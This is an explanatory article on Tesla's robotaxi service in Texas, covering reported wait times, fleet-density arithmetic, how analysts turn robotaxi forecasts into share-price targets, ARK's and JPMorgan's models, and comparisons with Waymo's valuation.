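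The Austin service had not obviously improved by early June. A Bloomberg reporter who tried it over several weeks found waits of up to 30 minutes, and at times the app blocked bookings because of "high service demand". One driverless car arrived but wouldn't start, and the remote assistant advised hailing another, which was 13 minutes away. Other cars stopped across the street from the right address or several buildings away.

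The reporter found that most of the cars were now driverless, though three rides in ten still had a monitor in the front seat. In January, just after the unsupervised rides began, a Tesla enthusiast named David Moss wrote that it had taken him 58 robotaxis to get one without a monitor.

Tesla's service in Dallas was worse. A Reuters reporter took nearly two hours to travel about five miles from Southern Methodist University to City Hall. The reporter searched for 36 minutes before the app offered a car, which was then 19 minutes away. The car avoided the main expressway and spent almost 35 minutes on ordinary streets, then stopped in a car park a 15-minute walk from City Hall. An agent said the area was "restricted", although it was inside the service area on Tesla's map. When the reporter first tried to book, Uber was showing an 8-minute wait and a 22-minute ride.

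Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported running the same test on Waymo, so there is no matching figure for its waits. The comparison would be awkward in Austin anyway, because customers there get Waymos through Uber, which also has human drivers. A customer who can't get a Waymo can usually still get a ride.

### Why a large map with few cars means long waits

Some of these waits follow from simple geometry. Suppose that *n* idle cars are scattered at random over an area of *A* square miles. The average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is about

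½ × √(*A* ÷ *n*).

The wait therefore depends on the area per idle car. If a company makes its service area four times larger without adding cars, the nearest idle car is on average twice as far away. The company needs four times as many idle cars to bring the wait back down.

The table applies the formula to Austin, using 245 square miles for Tesla and 130 for Waymo. It assumes that the road route is 30% longer than the straight line and that cars average 20 miles an hour. The numbers of idle cars are illustrative, except for 14, which was the size of Tesla's whole active unsupervised fleet in the city in late May.

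| Company | Idle cars | Distance to the nearest | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 14 | 2.1 miles | 8 minutes |
| Tesla | 4 | 3.9 miles | 15 minutes |
| Tesla | 1 | 7.8 miles | 31 minutes |
| Waymo | 100 | 0.6 miles | 2 minutes |

Tesla's 14 cars could offer a reasonable wait only if they were all free. If ten were busy, the average wait would be 15 minutes, about the middle of the range Reuters found in April. Tesla had about 50 cars in Austin then, with and without monitors, so many must have been busy, charging or off the road. Waymo could have two-thirds of its 300 cars occupied and still reach a passenger in a couple of minutes.

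Long pickups also reduce the number of rides each car can give. A car that drives 15 minutes to collect someone for a 20-minute ride is busy for 35 minutes, so it can give about 1.7 rides an hour. If the pickup takes 2 minutes, the same car can give about 2.7. A thinly spread fleet therefore serves fewer people per car, which leaves fewer cars idle and makes the next passenger wait even longer. Avoiding fast roads has the same effect because each ride takes longer.

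## How do analysts turn a robotaxi business into a share price?

Tesla's robotaxi fleet of about 30 cars is often hard to book and earns almost nothing, so analysts can't value the business from its current profits. Instead, they estimate what it would be worth at full size, often about ten years from now, and work back to a price today.

### From one car to one share

The calculation starts with what one car earns in a year:

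profit per car = (paid miles × fare per mile) − (all miles × cost per mile)

Suppose a robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year. That is about 164 miles a day, a little less than the 190 or so that Waymo's cars in Austin were driving. Passengers pay $1.60 a mile for 40,000 of those miles, and the car drives the rest empty. Every mile costs $0.65 for wear on the car, electricity, insurance, cleaning and remote staff. Over the year, the car takes in $64,000, costs $39,000 to run and earns $25,000.

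That profit is in line with at least one bank's forecast. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) predicts about 6 million robotaxis worldwide in 2035, with yearly revenue of roughly $415 billion and gross profit of about $150 billion. Per car, that is about $69,000 of revenue and $25,000 of gross profit. Shareholders would get less than $25,000, because the company still has to pay for research, head office and tax out of its gross profit.

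The analyst then multiplies the profit per car by the number of cars to get the business's yearly profit. The analyst multiplies that by an earnings multiple, which is the number of years' profit that investors will pay for a company. An analyst who uses a multiple of 25, compared with about 18 for the S&P 500 in December 2026, assumes that investors will still expect decent growth from the robotaxi business once it is large.

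This gives a value in the future, which the analyst has to discount, because investors want a return for waiting and for taking a risk. If they require 10% a year, $110 next year is worth $100 today. The analyst then multiplies by the probability that the business succeeds at all. The whole calculation is

value today = *p* × (*N* × *E* × *M*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*n*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *N* the number of cars, *E* the yearly profit per car, *M* the earnings multiple, *r* the required return and *n* the number of years. It treats failure as worth nothing.

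Tesla also sells cars, batteries and software, so many analysts value each business separately and add the results, a method called sum-of-the-parts valuation. They then divide the total by the number of shares to get a value per share. A robotaxi business worth $1 trillion today would account for about $267 of Tesla's share price, using the January 2026 count of 3.75 billion shares.

### What it would take to be worth $1 trillion

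For robotaxis to be worth $1 trillion today at a required return of 10% a year, they must be worth $2.59 trillion in ten years. At 25 times earnings, Tesla would then need about $104 billion a year in profit from them. If each car earned $25,000 a year in profit, that would take about 4.15 million cars.

The example so far assumes that success is certain. The table changes one assumption at a time, then three together in the last row. The middle column gives today's value of 4.15 million cars, and the last column gives the number of cars that would be worth $1 trillion.

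| Assumption | Value today | Cars needed for $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | $1 trillion | 4.15 million |
| Each car earns $15,000 | $600 billion | 6.9 million |
| Each car earns $10,000 | $400 billion | 10.4 million |
| Tesla gets there three years late | $751 billion | 5.5 million |
| Tesla gets there five years late | $621 billion | 6.7 million |
| The chance of success is 50% | $500 billion | 8.3 million |
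| The chance of success is 25% | $250 billion | 16.6 million |
| $15,000 a car, three years late, 50% chance | $225 billion | 18.4 million |

The odds and the profit per car matter most. Halving either one halves the value, and reasonable people can disagree by a factor of two about both. A year's delay cuts the value by only 9%, so Tesla would have to be more than seven years late to lose half of it. This helps explain why investors have forgiven Musk so many missed dates.

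A delay could still reduce Tesla's value by more than the formula shows. If Waymo or another company signs up the passengers in the meantime, Tesla will end up with fewer cars, lower fares or both.

Profit per car also depends heavily on the fare. In the example, cutting the fare from $1.60 to $1.10 a mile reduces the profit from $25,000 to $5,000, because the running costs stay the same. Tesla would then need about 21 million cars.

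The required return of 10% is probably too low for Tesla. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October 2026, and *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. If the benchmark were 3.5%, Waymo would be paying 8.75%. Shareholders normally want a higher return than lenders because the company has to pay lenders first, and Waymo's robotaxi service is much more established than Tesla's. At a required return of 15%, Tesla would need 6.5 million robotaxis in ten years for the business to be worth $1 trillion today.

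The example also leaves out the upfront cost of the cars. Counterpoint Research (2026) forecasts sales of 1.3 million robotaxis in 2035 for $54 billion, or about $41,500 each. At that price, 4.15 million cars would cost $172 billion. Tesla would spend less because it builds its own cars. It could also let customers or outside companies own some of them, but it would then have to share the fares.

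### Is the market big enough?

Even with no overheads or taxes, Tesla would need 69% of the $150 billion of gross profit that Goldman Sachs expects all the world's robotaxis to make in 2035 to earn the $104 billion of profit in the example. The $104 billion is only a quarter of the $415 billion that Goldman expects robotaxis to take in fares that year, but this compares profit with revenue and so understates the market share Tesla would need.

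The number of cars raises the same problem, since 4.15 million is also 69% of Goldman's 6 million. The Miami Herald reported that Goldman forecast 3.1 million robotaxis in China in 2035, which leaves about 2.9 million in the rest of the world. Even if Tesla had every robotaxi outside China, it would need a large share of those in China to reach 4.15 million.

The example runs to 2036, a year beyond Goldman's forecast, which gives the global fleet more time to grow. Goldman expects about 1 million robotaxis in 2030, so its forecast implies growth of about 43% a year from then to 2035. Another year at that rate would bring the fleet to 8.6 million, and Tesla would need just under half of it. If China still had half, Tesla would need almost every robotaxi outside China.

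Goldman recently raised its forecast for US robotaxi revenue in 2030 from $7 billion to $19 billion, and the new figure could still be far too low. The earlier forecast assumed 35,000 cars, each taking in $200,000 a year, so it described a small fleet of busy cars charging high fares. Tesla needs a very large fleet, and it would probably have to charge less to fill its cars.

How much less depends on whether robotaxis replace other taxis or people's own cars. Goldman estimates that owning and running a car in the United States costs $0.77 to $1.00 a mile, while a ride-hailing trip costs more than $2. The $1.60 fare in the example would attract people who already use Uber, but it would give few people a financial reason to sell their cars. A $1 fare would create a far larger market, but Goldman expects the cost per mile in the United States to be only somewhat below $1 by 2035. The dispute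 about the size of the market is therefore largely about whether costs will fall much further than Goldman expects, as optimists need them to.

### What "a trillion-dollar market" means

A trillion-dollar figure for robotaxis can refer to either the industry's yearly revenue or a company's value. At Goldman's gross margin figure of about 36% and a multiple of 25 times gross profit, $1 trillion of yearly revenue would support companies worth about $9 trillion, so confusing the two can produce a ninefold error.

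Cathie Wood did much to popularise the revenue meaning. She runs ARK Invest, an American fund manager that has long owned Tesla shares. In 2023 she predicted that robotaxis would bring in $8 trillion to $10 trillion of revenue by 2030, according to Fortune (2023). In a later interview, Morningstar's *Cathie Wood*, she put the autonomous mobility market at $10 trillion. Even $8 trillion is 19 times Goldman's figure for 2035, and Wood expected it five years sooner.

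Analysts at banks and research firms also use figures in the trillions of dollars. Star-Telegram's *Tesla stock gets new SpaceX boost in Wall Street bull case* reported that Tom Narayan of RBC Capital assumes a $4.2 trillion robotaxi market, of which Tesla would need only a small share. It also reported that Emmanuel Rosner of Wolfe Research expects Tesla's robotaxis to earn $250 billion of revenue by 2035 and to support $2.75 trillion of equity value, which is a measure of what the business is worth, not the size of the market.

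Market-research vendors also sell forecasts. Meticulous Research's *Robotaxi Market Analysis and Forecast* (2025) puts the market at $1,487 billion in 2035, up from $4.1 billion in 2025. That figure includes goods transport and assumes growth of 80% a year. The vendor's public summary explains little of the method, so the figure deserves less weight than Goldman's.

| Source of estimate | Amount | What it measures |
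| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterpoint Research | $54 billion in 2035 | Yearly sales of robotaxi vehicles |
| Goldman Sachs | $48 billion in 2035 | Yearly robotaxi revenue in the United States |
| Goldman Sachs | $415 billion in 2035 | Yearly robotaxi revenue worldwide |
| Meticulous Research | $1.49 trillion in 2035 | Yearly market for carrying passengers and goods |
| Goldman Sachs | $2 trillion in 2035 | Yearly revenue from all autonomous vehicles, including trucks and private cars |
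| Wolfe Research | $2.75 trillion | Value of Tesla's robotaxi business |
| Cathie Wood | $8–10 trillion by 2030 | Yearly robotaxi revenue worldwide |

Rosner's and Goldman's forecasts can't both be right. Rosner's $250 billion for Tesla alone is 60% of Goldman's forecast for the world market and more than five times its forecast for the US market. If Rosner's $2.75 trillion is a value for 2035, it is worth about $1.17 trillion in mid-2026 at a required return of 10%. That is close to the $1 trillion example, so Tesla's market value in July 2026 made sense under Rosner's forecast but little sense under Goldman's.

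### Price targets in July 2026

Tesla's shares cost about $403 in early July 2026, before the second-quarter results. The table compares that price with the published targets, most of which come from Star-Telegram. The Jefferies target comes from Teslarati's *Tesla gets price target upgrade on heels of crazy successful auto quarter*. The $450 from Morningstar's *Is Tesla Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* (2026) is an estimate of the shares' long-term value, not a prediction of next year's price.

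| Firm | Target | Compared with $403 | Role of robotaxis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wedbush | $600 | +49% | Central, together with AI |
| RBC Capital | $500 | +24% | Tesla's strongest long-term opportunity |
| Bank of America | $460 | +14% | The main reason to buy |
| Morningstar | $450 | +12% | Included, but car deliveries drove the latest increase |
| Morgan Stanley | $415 | +3% | $125 a share, or 30% |
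| Jefferies | $400 | −1% | Likely to make losses at first |
| Goldman Sachs | $375 | −7% | No figure reported |

JPMorgan's target was $475. Goldman's and Wedbush's targets differed by $225 a share, or about $840 billion for the whole company, which is several times what Waymo was worth. Such a wide range is normal when analysts disagree about the odds of success and the profit per car, because the estimated value is proportional to both.

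By October the average target was $397.83 and the shares were at $368.06, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Cathie Wood's ARK Now Sees Tesla at $4,400 a Share by 2031*. Of 44 ratings, 21 were "hold", 19 were some form of "buy" and 4 were some form of "sell". The average target was about 8% above the share price. A target usually covers a year, and investors who require 10% a year would expect the shares to gain 10% in that time anyway. The average analyst therefore thought Tesla was priced about right.

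Targets also tend to follow the share price and the latest results. Morningstar raised its estimate from $425 to $450 because it expected more car deliveries in 2026. Jefferies raised its target from $375 to $400 largely for the same reason, and neither change reflected any progress in robotaxis.

### Morgan Stanley's parts

Zhitong Finance's *Morgan Stanley raises Tesla's target to $415* (2026) sets out the full breakdown Morgan Stanley published of its target. The last column multiplies each part by 3.75 billion shares.

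| Business | Per share | Share of target | Value of the business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network services | $144 | 35% | $540 billion |
| Robotaxis | $125 | 30% | $469 billion |
| Humanoid robots | $60 | 14% | $225 billion |
| Cars | $45 | 11% | $169 billion |
| Energy | $40 | 10% | $150 billion |

Car sales brought in about 71% of Tesla's revenue in the second quarter but account for only a ninth of the target. Network services probably consist mostly of software and subscriptions for Tesla owners, including FSD. If so, almost two-thirds of the target depends on Tesla's self-driving software. An investor who thought the software would never work without supervision would subtract the $125 and perhaps much of the $144.

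Morgan Stanley forecast 1,500 Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2026, including those with a human supervisor, and 30,000 by 2030. If each car earned $25,000 a year, 30,000 cars would earn $750 million a year, less than a third of what Tesla spent on research and development in the second quarter of 2026 alone. At 25 times earnings, the fleet would be worth about $19 billion.

Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030 is cautious, so nearly all of the $469 billion must come from growth after that, in the years that are hardest to predict. Under the assumptions in the $1 trillion example, Tesla would need about 1.95 million cars in 2036, so the fleet would have to double every year for six years after reaching 30,000. If the analysts allow until 2040 instead, Tesla would need 2.85 million cars, and the fleet would have to grow by about 58% a year for ten years.

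Tesla enthusiasts can roughly agree on what the company is worth and still disagree about which businesses make it valuable. Musk predicted in September 2025 that about 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus, as Axios' *Musk* (2025) reported, while Morgan Stanley attributes 14% to humanoid robots. ARK has left FSD subscriptions out of its public model because it expects robotaxis to dwarf them, according to Asianet Newsable. In Morgan Stanley's split, subscriptions are probably a large part of the most valuable business.

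### ARK Invest's model

On 19 October 2026, ARK forecast that Tesla's share price would reach $4,400 in 2031, twelve times the October price. This is the most optimistic of the well-known forecasts. ARK is a large Tesla shareholder, so it has a financial interest in other people believing the forecast. Ehsan put its holding at 2,759,800 shares at the end of June, worth about $1 billion in October.

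ARK uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Its analysts choose a range of plausible values for each input, such as the launch date or the number of cars Tesla can build. A computer then draws a random value from each range, calculates the resulting share price, and repeats the process many times. *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2029* (Keeney, Korus and Maguire, 2024) describes an earlier version with 45 inputs and a million simulations. ARK's main forecast is the average result. Its bear case is the price that a quarter of the simulations fall below, and its bull case is the price that a quarter exceed.

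The 2026 version has 32 inputs. EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026) gives the main results for 2031:

- 8.1 million robotaxis deployed in total by then, not all of them in service at once
- $753 billion of yearly net revenue from rides
- $1.45 trillion of yearly revenue for the whole company
- $902 billion of EBITDA, up from $15 billion in 2025
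- a market value of $17.5 trillion

金融界's *方舟预测特斯拉(TSLA.US) 2031 年涨 1100%，五年内或合并 SpaceX(SPCX.US)* (2026) adds a bear case of $3,300 and a bull case of $5,000. It puts the robotaxi business at $13.31 trillion of Tesla's $16.4 trillion enterprise value (market value plus debt minus cash). ARK values Tesla at about 18 times EBITDA, which is not outlandish for a fast-growing company, so the huge price comes mainly from the profit forecast.

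To meet that forecast, Tesla's EBITDA would have to almost double every year for six years. ARK also expects Tesla alone to collect 1.8 times as much from rides in 2031 as Goldman expects all robotaxis worldwide to collect in 2035. ARK's forecast is higher partly because it assumes lower costs, which would allow lower fares and a bigger market. ARK estimates that a Cybercab will cost 40% less per mile to operate than a Waymo used equally heavily, partly because Tesla relies on cameras and builds its own cars. But ARK still assumes that Tesla can deploy millions of cars within about five years.

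ARK's bear case also leaves out the most important bad outcome, in which Tesla has no robotaxi service at all. In 2024, Keeney and colleagues considered the chance that Tesla would fail to launch one within five years to be negligible. They calculated that without robotaxis the 2029 share price would be about $350 instead of $2,600. Their bear case was $2,000 because it assumed that robotaxis would still succeed, but somewhat less.

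ARK's 2021 model put the chance that Tesla would achieve full self-driving within about five years at 50%, up from 30%, according to Fortune (2021). By 2024, ARK was treating a robotaxi launch as practically certain. Raising the probability from 50% to 100% doubles the expected value of the robotaxis, even if nothing else in the forecast changes.

Some of ARK's earlier forecasts can now be checked against Tesla's share price. In 2021 it predicted $3,000 a share for 2025, with a bear case of $1,500. Adjusted for Tesla's three-for-one split in 2022, those are $1,000 and $500. The highest price of 2025 was $498.83, just below the bear case. In 2022 ARK set a target of $4,600 for 2026, or $1,533 after the split, which is more than three times Tesla's highest price in the first half of 2026. The shares did pass an older target of $1,400 for 2024, or $467 after the split, when they briefly traded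 above it in December 2024, before Tesla had any robotaxis.

Like Musk's forecasts, ARK's 2024 model has so far been more accurate about the launch date than about scale. Keeney and colleagues expected the robotaxi service to start in late 2025, which was about right. They also expected production to grow by 45% a year after 2024, which would have meant roughly 2.6 million cars in 2025. Tesla delivered 1.64 million that year.

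Other investors give ARK's forecast little weight. At a required return of 10%, $4,400 in 2031 is worth about $2,700 in October 2026. If the only alternative were that Tesla became worthless, a share price of $368 would imply about a one-in-seven chance that ARK's forecast comes true. Tesla would be worth something without robotaxis, so the implied chance is lower than that. Wood accepts that people will disagree about how quickly the fleet will grow, and said in an interview with Switzer that anyone who found ARK's assumption too aggressive could lower it in the new model and get a different price.

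### A bearish model

Bearish forecasts are usually simpler, because an analyst who doubts the robotaxis has less to model. In July 2026, *Tesla Stock Fell 15% Thursday. Here's What Could Drive It Through 2026* (Henson, 2026) used a simple model to value the shares at about $290, some 9% below the price after the second-quarter results. The article comes from TIKR, which sells software for investors.

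TIKR's *Tesla Rose 5% Today. Here’s Where the Stock Could Go in 2026* lists the inputs of a later version: revenue growth of about 14% a year, operating profit of about 7% of revenue, and an eventual share price of about 105 times earnings. Analysts expected revenue of about $106 billion for 2026. At 14% growth, revenue would reach $179 billion in 2030, and operating profit would be $12.5 billion. After tax at 21%, Tesla would earn about $9.9 billion. At 105 times earnings, it would be worth $1.04 trillion, or $277 a share using the January 2026 share count.

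This model has no line for robotaxis but still depends on them. Nobody would pay 105 times earnings in 2030 for a company whose profits were going to keep growing at 14%, so investors would have to expect something much bigger to follow. At 25 times earnings, the same profit supports only about $66 a share. That is less than the $85 Morgan Stanley assigns to cars and energy together, and both figures are a small fraction of any price at which Tesla traded in 2026.

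### What investors pay for Waymo

Analysts can check these valuations against Waymo's, because investors have put money directly into Waymo. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). In December it was in early talks about letting employees sell shares at a valuation of about $140 billion (中财网, 2026, *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐*).

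At the February valuation, Waymo was worth about $42 million for each of the roughly 3,000 cars it had in June, and about $252,000 for each of the roughly 500,000 paid rides it gave per week.

Morgan Stanley's target implies a value of $469 billion for Tesla's robotaxis. This is the best figure to compare with Waymo, since Tesla's full market value includes its other businesses. Divided among the roughly 30 cars running without an employee in Texas in late July, it comes to almost $16 billion per car, about 370 times the figure for Waymo. Tesla's cars were probably driving between 38,000 and 64,000 unsupervised miles a week. At Waymo's average of about 7.8 miles per ride, that is 5,000 to 8,000 rides a week, or $57 million to $96 million per weekly ride. This is 230 to 380 times Waymo's figure, a gap similar to the one per car.

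These ratios are a poor way to value a young business, because the number of cars can change much faster than the company's prospects. A company about to launch its first car would have an infinite value per car, whatever its prospects. By October, Waymo had 4,000 cars, so its value per car at the February valuation had dropped by a quarter to $31.5 million, although nothing had gone wrong. Tesla's ratio also depends heavily on which count is used. The published counts from May to July ranged from 14 to 96, which would put the value anywhere from $4.9 billion to $33 billion per car.

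Waymo's value is a price that a small group of investors negotiated in private, and such investors often get protections that ordinary shareholders don't have. The value of Tesla's robotaxis is one bank's estimate, which excludes whatever the same software earns from Tesla owners.

Comparing planned fleets is fairer, because investors are paying for future cars. Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). At its $126 billion valuation, that is $6.3 million per car. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 30,000 Tesla robotaxis in 2030 gives $15.6 million per car. Tesla's value per car is then about two and a half times Waymo's, down from several hundred times, although Tesla gets three more years to build its fleet. To justify even that gap, Tesla would have to grow much faster than Waymo after 2030 or earn much more from each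 car.

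## What did JPMorgan say about Tesla's robotaxis?

JPMorgan, the largest bank in the United States, praised a ride in a Tesla robotaxi in July 2025 while advising clients against the stock. In June 2026 a new analyst more than tripled the bank's price target, to $475. But he did not recommend buying the shares, and by December he had cut his target to $430.

JPMorgan rates a stock by comparing it with the others that the same analyst covers. "Overweight" means the analyst expects the stock to do better than the average of that group, "underweight" means worse, and "neutral" means about the same. Journalists often translate these ratings as buy, sell and hold. The table lists the bank's targets for Tesla over this period.

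| Date | Analyst | Rating | Target | Reason or occasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 July 2025 | Ryan Brinkman | Underweight | $115 | Shares too expensive |
| 3 October 2025 | Ryan Brinkman | Underweight | $150 | Third-quarter deliveries |
| 30 January 2026 | Ryan Brinkman | Underweight | $145 | Fourth-quarter results |
| 5 June 2026 | Rajat Gupta | Neutral | $475 | New analyst, new method |
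| 23 July 2026 | Rajat Gupta | Neutral | $445 | Second-quarter results |
| 28 September 2026 | Rajat Gupta | Neutral | $415 | Lower sales forecast |
| 22 October 2026 | Rajat Gupta | Neutral | $430 | Third-quarter results |

### A good ride and a $115 target

Jose Asumendi, JPMorgan's head of global automotive research, tested the Austin service for a full day in July 2025. TipRanks quoted him as saying it was "certainly solid and felt like a safe ride at all times". A safety monitor still sat in the front of every car. Asumendi added that the future of Tesla's service and of its rivals would depend on data on accident-free driving, which a day of rides can't provide.

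Brinkman, not Asumendi, set the rating on the stock. A few weeks before the ride, JPMorgan had put Tesla among its "six stocks to short", or bet against, and called the robotaxi project "likely to disappoint". Brinkman's advice didn't change after the ride, although Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi wins over firm that said it was ‘likely to disappoint’* presented it as having changed the firm's mind. According to GuruFocus' *Tesla Draws Optimism From JPMorgan on Robotaxi Debut*, his $115 target was 65% below the share price, and he thought Tesla's valuation was unjustified compared with those of the other very large American technology companies. He kept the rating and the target on 24 July, the day after the second-quarter results, which he said had missed expectations in many ways (*JPMorgan belässt Tesla auf 'Underweight'* (2025)).

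There is no contradiction here. A passenger can enjoy the ride and still think that the company's shares cost three times what they should.

Brinkman later made only small changes to his target. *JPMorgan hebt Ziel für Tesla auf 150 Dollar* (2025) reported that he raised it to $150 when Tesla published its third-quarter sales. He cut it to $145 in January, which was again 65% below the share price, according to MarketBeat's calculation. He repeated the $145 target in April after Tesla built 50,363 more cars in a quarter than it delivered, the widest such gap in its history, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) down 20% in 2026* (2026). Musk replied "lol" on X.

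### Why Gupta raised the target to $475

Gupta took over from Brinkman in early May 2026 and published his first rating on 5 June. His target was 13.5% above the previous day's closing price of $418.45. According to the Miami Herald's *JPMorgan significantly raises Tesla stock price target*, the main difference between the two men was that Brinkman valued Tesla as a car maker, while Gupta treated it as a "physical AI" company that would enter several new markets.

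Gupta's central argument was vertical integration, in which one company makes most of its product's parts. Tesla designs the car, its computer and its driving software, and also builds batteries and robots. He thought investors still underrated the head start this gave Tesla, according to BNN Bloomberg's *JP Morgan upgrades Tesla to ‘neutral’, sees robotics driving long-term growth* (2026), a Reuters story.

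Gupta compared Tesla with Amazon, which bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva and also built a huge cloud-computing business, AWS. Tesla could similarly use its Optimus robots in its own factories to lower the cost of making cars, then sell them once they had been shown to work. Much of the case for the upgrade was therefore about humanoid robots, and Gupta expected there to be 30 million of them worldwide by 2040.

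Quartz reported that he divided Tesla's opportunity into cars, energy storage, robotaxis, humanoid robots and infrastructure licensing. He estimated that all companies' combined sales in these markets could approach $3.9 trillion within a decade. He forecast that Tesla's own revenue would grow about 21% a year, from $95 billion in 2026 to about $203 billion in 2030.

Services, self-driving and robots would supply close to half of the $108 billion increase. Half would be about $54 billion, or 27% of Tesla's revenue in 2030. Robotaxis could supply only part of that, unless Gupta was far more optimistic than Goldman Sachs, which expects all robotaxis in the United States to bring in $19 billion that year.

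Gupta expected earnings to grow faster than revenue, from $1.95 a share in 2026 to about $7.50 in 2030. If the number of shares stayed constant, Tesla would have to make about 80% more profit from each dollar of sales. That's possible if much of the new revenue comes from software, which costs little to supply to one more customer. Gupta forecast that earnings would grow 50% a year once growth accelerated in 2028. If that rate applies to 2029 and 2030, earnings would be $3.33 a share in 2028, and three-quarters of the four-year increase would come in the last two years.

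### What the target assumes about the years after 2030

Gupta's target is a high multiple even of the earnings he forecast for four years later:

$475 ÷ $7.50 ≈ 63.

An investor who paid $475 in mid-2026 and wanted a return of 10% a year would need the shares to reach

$475 × 1.10⁴ ≈ $695

by mid-2030. That is about 93 times that year's earnings. Someone who bought at the actual price of $418.45 would need about $613, or 82 times earnings.

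If investors in 2030 instead paid 25 times earnings, the multiple used earlier for a robotaxi business that is already large, the shares would cost $187.50. At a required return of 10%, that is worth about $128 in mid-2026, which is less than Brinkman's target of $145. So an investor could accept all of Gupta's forecasts up to 2030 and still agree with Brinkman about the price. The other $347 of the $475 depends on what happens after 2030. If the multiple fell to 25 by 2035, Tesla would have to earn about $45 a share that year for the investor to still make 10% a year. Earnings would have to grow 43% a year for another five years to reach that level.

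Gupta warned that Tesla needed regulators' approval and had to show that its cars were safe in large numbers, and that some of the technology was still immature. A gain of 13.5% is also not especially generous for a stock this risky. JPMorgan did not recommend the stock, although Gupta's target was well above the Wall Street average of $404.

The timing of the rating attracted some attention because Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had just offered to host Musk at an economic forum to discuss SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, and banks earn large fees from listings. But American rules bar a bank's dealmakers from directing its research, and Gupta had taken over coverage of Tesla a month earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that the bank's other business affected the rating.

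### The June and July notes

杨 reported in *摩根大通下调特斯拉二季度交付预期* that on 24 June Gupta lowered his forecast of Tesla's second-quarter deliveries from 430,500 to 420,000, and his forecast of its 2026 earnings from $1.95 to $1.90 a share. Gupta saw little sign that higher petrol prices were helping electric cars in the United States.

On 29 June JPMorgan cited counts of 84 Tesla and 640 Waymo robotaxis in Texas and called Tesla's small fleet a deliberate choice. Gupta must have known how small it was when he upgraded the stock, because the state had published its first official count the week before (Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026)).

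Tesla then delivered 14% more cars in the second quarter than Gupta had forecast. Basenor's *JPMorgan Holds $475 Tesla Target After Q2 Delivery Beat* (2026) shows that energy storage also beat his forecast, by 23%. Gupta changed neither the rating nor the target. His valuation depends mostly on the 2030s, so one good quarter for cars has little effect on it.

JPMorgan cut its target to $445 on 23 July in response to the second-quarter results, according to *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026), a bulletin from the German news agency dpa-AFX. 金融界's *小摩：下调特斯拉目标价至450美元，短期震荡无损长期潜力* (2026) gives $450, but later reports agree on $445. Gupta blamed disappointing profit margins on subsidised car loans, warranty costs in energy storage, more expensive raw materials and lower income from selling regulatory credits. Tesla's adjusted earnings were 74 cents a share in the first half. To reach Gupta's June forecast of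 $1.90, it would have needed $1.16 in the second half, 57% more than in the first.

Gupta was more positive about the robotaxis. Tesla's management had said it was prioritizing miles driven over fleet size, and was being careful because regulators and the press were watching closely. Unsupervised mileage had grown 10% a week since January, and Gupta considered the safety record good so far.

Both points deserve some caution. Steady growth of 10% a week to a total of 380,000 miles implies about 23,000 miles a week in mid-June. To cover that distance, the 14 unsupervised cars that volunteers counted that week would each have had to drive about 240 miles a day, compared with about 190 for a Waymo in Austin. Either the volunteers missed some cars or the growth was less steady than it sounds. American drivers have roughly one crash reported to the police per half a million miles, so an average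 human driver would also have had a good chance of covering Tesla's 380,000 miles without one.

### The August meeting

JPMorgan's analysts then visited Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, met its investor relations team, and published their account on 19 August. Tesla told them that the next large expansion of the fleet depended on version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software, due by the end of the year. Tesla was already testing about 40% of the new version's seven core technologies in its robotaxis. 许 reported in *关于Robotaxi规模化部署和Optimus机器人上市节奏，这是摩根大通特斯拉工厂的最新调研* that the bank expected growth to speed up between late 2026 and early 2027.

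Tesla was also limiting how many Model Ys it added because it expected to have Cybercabs soon. Benzinga's *JPMorgan Says Tesla Is Confident of Scaling Cybercab Operations* (2026) quoted the bank as saying that Tesla "expressed confidence in its ability to scale Cybercab in the near-term".

Costs are one reason to wait for the Cybercab. Tesla put the lifetime cost of a Model Y or Model 3 robotaxi at $0.50 to $0.60 a mile, and its long-run goal was about $0.30. The example car in the previous section, which earns $25,000 a year at a cost of $0.65 a mile, would earn $31,000 at $0.55 and $46,000 at $0.30. If Tesla reached its goal and fares didn't fall, it would need far fewer cars to justify the same share price.

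Electrek's *Tesla says FSD v15 is a ‘step-change,’ Optimus sells in 2027* objected that the bank had mostly repeated Tesla's claims without challenging them. Tesla had also presented earlier versions of the software as the decisive one. The criticism is fair for the August note, since meeting with investor relations helps an analyst learn a company's plans but is a poor way to check them. Gupta kept his neutral rating even though his target was now 31% above the share price of $339.30.

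### Was the small fleet a deliberate choice?

In a narrow sense, Tesla clearly chose to keep its Austin fleet small, since it could have put several hundred more Model Ys on the city's streets. It had plenty of cars, having built 50,000 more than it delivered in the first quarter alone. Texas's rules did little to limit the fleet, because an authorised company adds cars to the state's list itself. JPMorgan could see both facts in June.

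It is harder to tell why Tesla kept the fleet small. Perhaps the software was good enough for a much larger fleet, but Tesla preferred to wait for a cheaper car. Or perhaps more cars would have meant too many accidents or too much work for remote staff. Either choice would be deliberate, but the two would affect the shares very differently, because a year's delay would take far less off the value of the robotaxi business than a halved chance of success.

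Waiting for the Cybercab explains why Tesla didn't convert thousands of Model Ys, but not why it didn't add another hundred. At about $41,500 each, a hundred cars would cost about $4 million, which is trivial for Tesla. A preference for miles over cars doesn't explain it either. Passengers in Austin often found no car available, so extra cars would very probably have driven extra paid miles.

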